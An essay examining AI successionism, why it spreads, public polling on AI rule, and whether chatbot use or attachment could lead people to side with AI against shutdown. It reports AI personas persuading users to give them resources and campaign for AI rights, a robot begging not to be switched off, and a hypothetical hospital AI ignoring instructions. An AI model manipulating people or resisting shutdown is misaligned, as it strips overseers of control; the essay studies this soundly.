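Successionism is the view that AI replacing humanity as the dominant intelligence would be acceptable or good. A fatalist, by contrast, may dread that outcome. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines "our progeny". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has compared AI to children, whom parents guide for a time and then let go. Elon Musk has said that Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" in 2015 for siding with humans.

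Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, collects examples like these in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) and asks why such ideas spread, whether or not they are true. He starts from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Most people who build advanced AI know the argument that humans may lose control of it, and they also want to think of themselves as good. People outside the industry may find it sad that machines could make human skill and achievement irrelevant.

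People constantly invent and repeat stories about AI, and Kulveit argues that the stories which relieve this discomfort are more likely to catch on. Successionism relieves several kinds at once. It casts AI as humanity's rightful heir, which makes the builder a hero, the future good, and anyone who welcomes it part of the winning side. Claims of inevitability help by making human obsolescence "seem like destiny rather than defeat". Kulveit takes one of his examples from the essay by Mechanize's founders.

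This is close to rationalisation, but guilt plays a part as well as expectation. A voter who decides that the likely winner isn't so bad has usually done nothing to help him win, whereas an AI developer has helped to build the technology and so has something to excuse. Kulveit doesn't think most developers become successionists. He expects more of them to tell themselves that the risk is low, that the good guys should build it first, or that safety researchers need to be close to the technology.

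He also expects the pressure to be greatest among people who work near the frontier, and to grow as AGI approaches. A survey could check both predictions, but if it found a successionist culture inside AI companies, that could also be because people who like the idea of a machine successor choose to work on building one. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, when few readers could have felt an urgent need for comfort about AGI.

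One commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* doubted that people become successionists mainly to relieve discomfort, since many reached the view by reasoning about consciousness and value. The commenter added that critics could explain away fear of AI the same way, by saying that people enjoy having a terrible secret. Kulveit replied that questions about value and the far future are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, so he expects them to pick the reasons that suit what they already believe. He also said that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes.

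That reply is a fair warning, but it doesn't show why anyone believes what they do. Another commenter complained that people who write about the spread of ideas mostly want a scientific-sounding reason why their opponents are wrong, and rarely run experiments. Researchers could run one here by asking AI developers to write about either the harm their work might do or an unrelated subject, then measuring how acceptable they find the replacement of humanity. If Kulveit is right, those who had just thought about the harm should find replacement more acceptable.

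Some successionists don't rely on inevitability. A commenter on *Alignment and Succession*, another online essay, compares replacing humanity to replacing a poor forest with a better one. The commenter gives "replace every human with a copy of Claude 3 opus" as an example of a successionism that doesn't try to maximise a single quantity such as intelligence. Proving that governments could stop AGI wouldn't change the mind of someone with this kind of view, which concerns what is valuable.

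A reader's comment on Kulveit's essay suggests that people who think an AI takeover is inevitable are more likely to accept it and get on with their lives than to decide that it is noble. The comment compares this to how most people treat their own deaths. They accept that death will come, but they don't campaign for it and they still go to the doctor.

Few Americans appear to support successionism. Teslo reports that in a November 2026 Blue Rose poll, 72% opposed legal rights for AI, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% had a negative view of a future run by AI, and 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist. The remaining respondents in each case include people who were unsure, so at most about a third could have been comfortable with an AI-run future, and probably far fewer were. Supporting legal rights for AI also doesn't make someone a successionist, since a person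 can want AI to be protected from mistreatment without wanting it to run the country.

### From using a chatbot to taking its side

Using a chatbot is cheap, legal and easy to stop, whereas helping an AI system evade shutdown is none of these. Some evidence still suggests that small concessions lead to large ones. In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported an experiment in which they asked Californian householders to display a tiny sign about safe driving. About two weeks later, a different person asked to put a huge, ugly sign on the lawn. Of those who had agreed to the tiny sign, 76% agreed to the huge one, compared with 17% of people who had received no earlier request.

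The usual explanation is that people who do a small favour begin to see themselves as supporters of the cause. Reluctant users of AI are the least likely to see themselves this way. An accountant who uses a chatbot because her manager insists can attribute her use to the manager, not to any support for AI. If she is also angry about having to use it, she might be especially willing to shut AI down.

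People who have grown fond of an AI system are more likely to side with it than people who use it reluctantly. Kulveit writes that some of the characters played by ChatGPT 4o, an older OpenAI model, have already persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. In the Pew survey, one in ten adults used chatbots for emotional support, and a smaller share used them for companionship. Most of these people presumably don't plan to help an AI escape, but if any did, affection would be a more likely motive than a belief that resistance was futile.

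Aike Horstmann and colleagues (2018) had volunteers talk to a small humanoid robot and then told them they could switch it off if they liked. The robot begged 43 of them not to, and 13 of those 43 left it on. The 13 were given a choice, so they weren't defying an order, and leaving the robot on harmed nobody. But the result suggests that pity can lead people to side with a machine they have just met, even without a prediction about who will win.

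Using AI could also make people depend on it, and so become more willing to accommodate it, without changing their opinions of it. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system schedule its surgeries and stops training staff to do it by hand. Five years later, the system begins to ignore instructions. The managers may dislike it as much as before and still hesitate to switch it off, because patients would miss their surgeries.

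Many experts expect people to accept much more control by AI than they do today. For *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) invited more than 4,000 specialists to take a survey, and 386 answered at least one question. Of these, 56% expected AI to influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions once it becomes significantly more advanced. Many predicted in written answers that people would accept this passively. Only 33% expected people to be more satisfied than dissatisfied with AI by then, which suggests that many expected people to put up with AI rather than welcome it.

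These are predictions by a small, self-selected group, so they don't show what the public will do. They are also about an AI-led economy, not which side people would take in a conflict. Someone could let AI systems make nearly all decisions about loans, hiring and hospital schedules and still obey a government order to disconnect them.

The Pew, Gallup and Blue Rose surveys don't measure whether individuals go from using AI reluctantly to siding with it. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for several years and ask how often they use AI, whether they would rather not use it, how attached they are to it, and whether they think governments could stop it. Each year, participants would also read about a system like the hospital's, with a stated chance that its engineers will regain control, and say whether they would help the engineers, help the AI or stay out of it.

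The researchers could also give a random half of the non-users a free chatbot subscription to see whether using a chatbot changes their answers. Suppose reluctant users became more willing to help the AI at the same stated odds, and those who thought governments were powerless changed most. Resignation would then be a plausible link between using a chatbot and siding with AI. If only the people who had grown attached to their chatbots changed, campaigners worried about allegiance to AI should pay more attention to how companies design AI companions than to speeches about inevitability.
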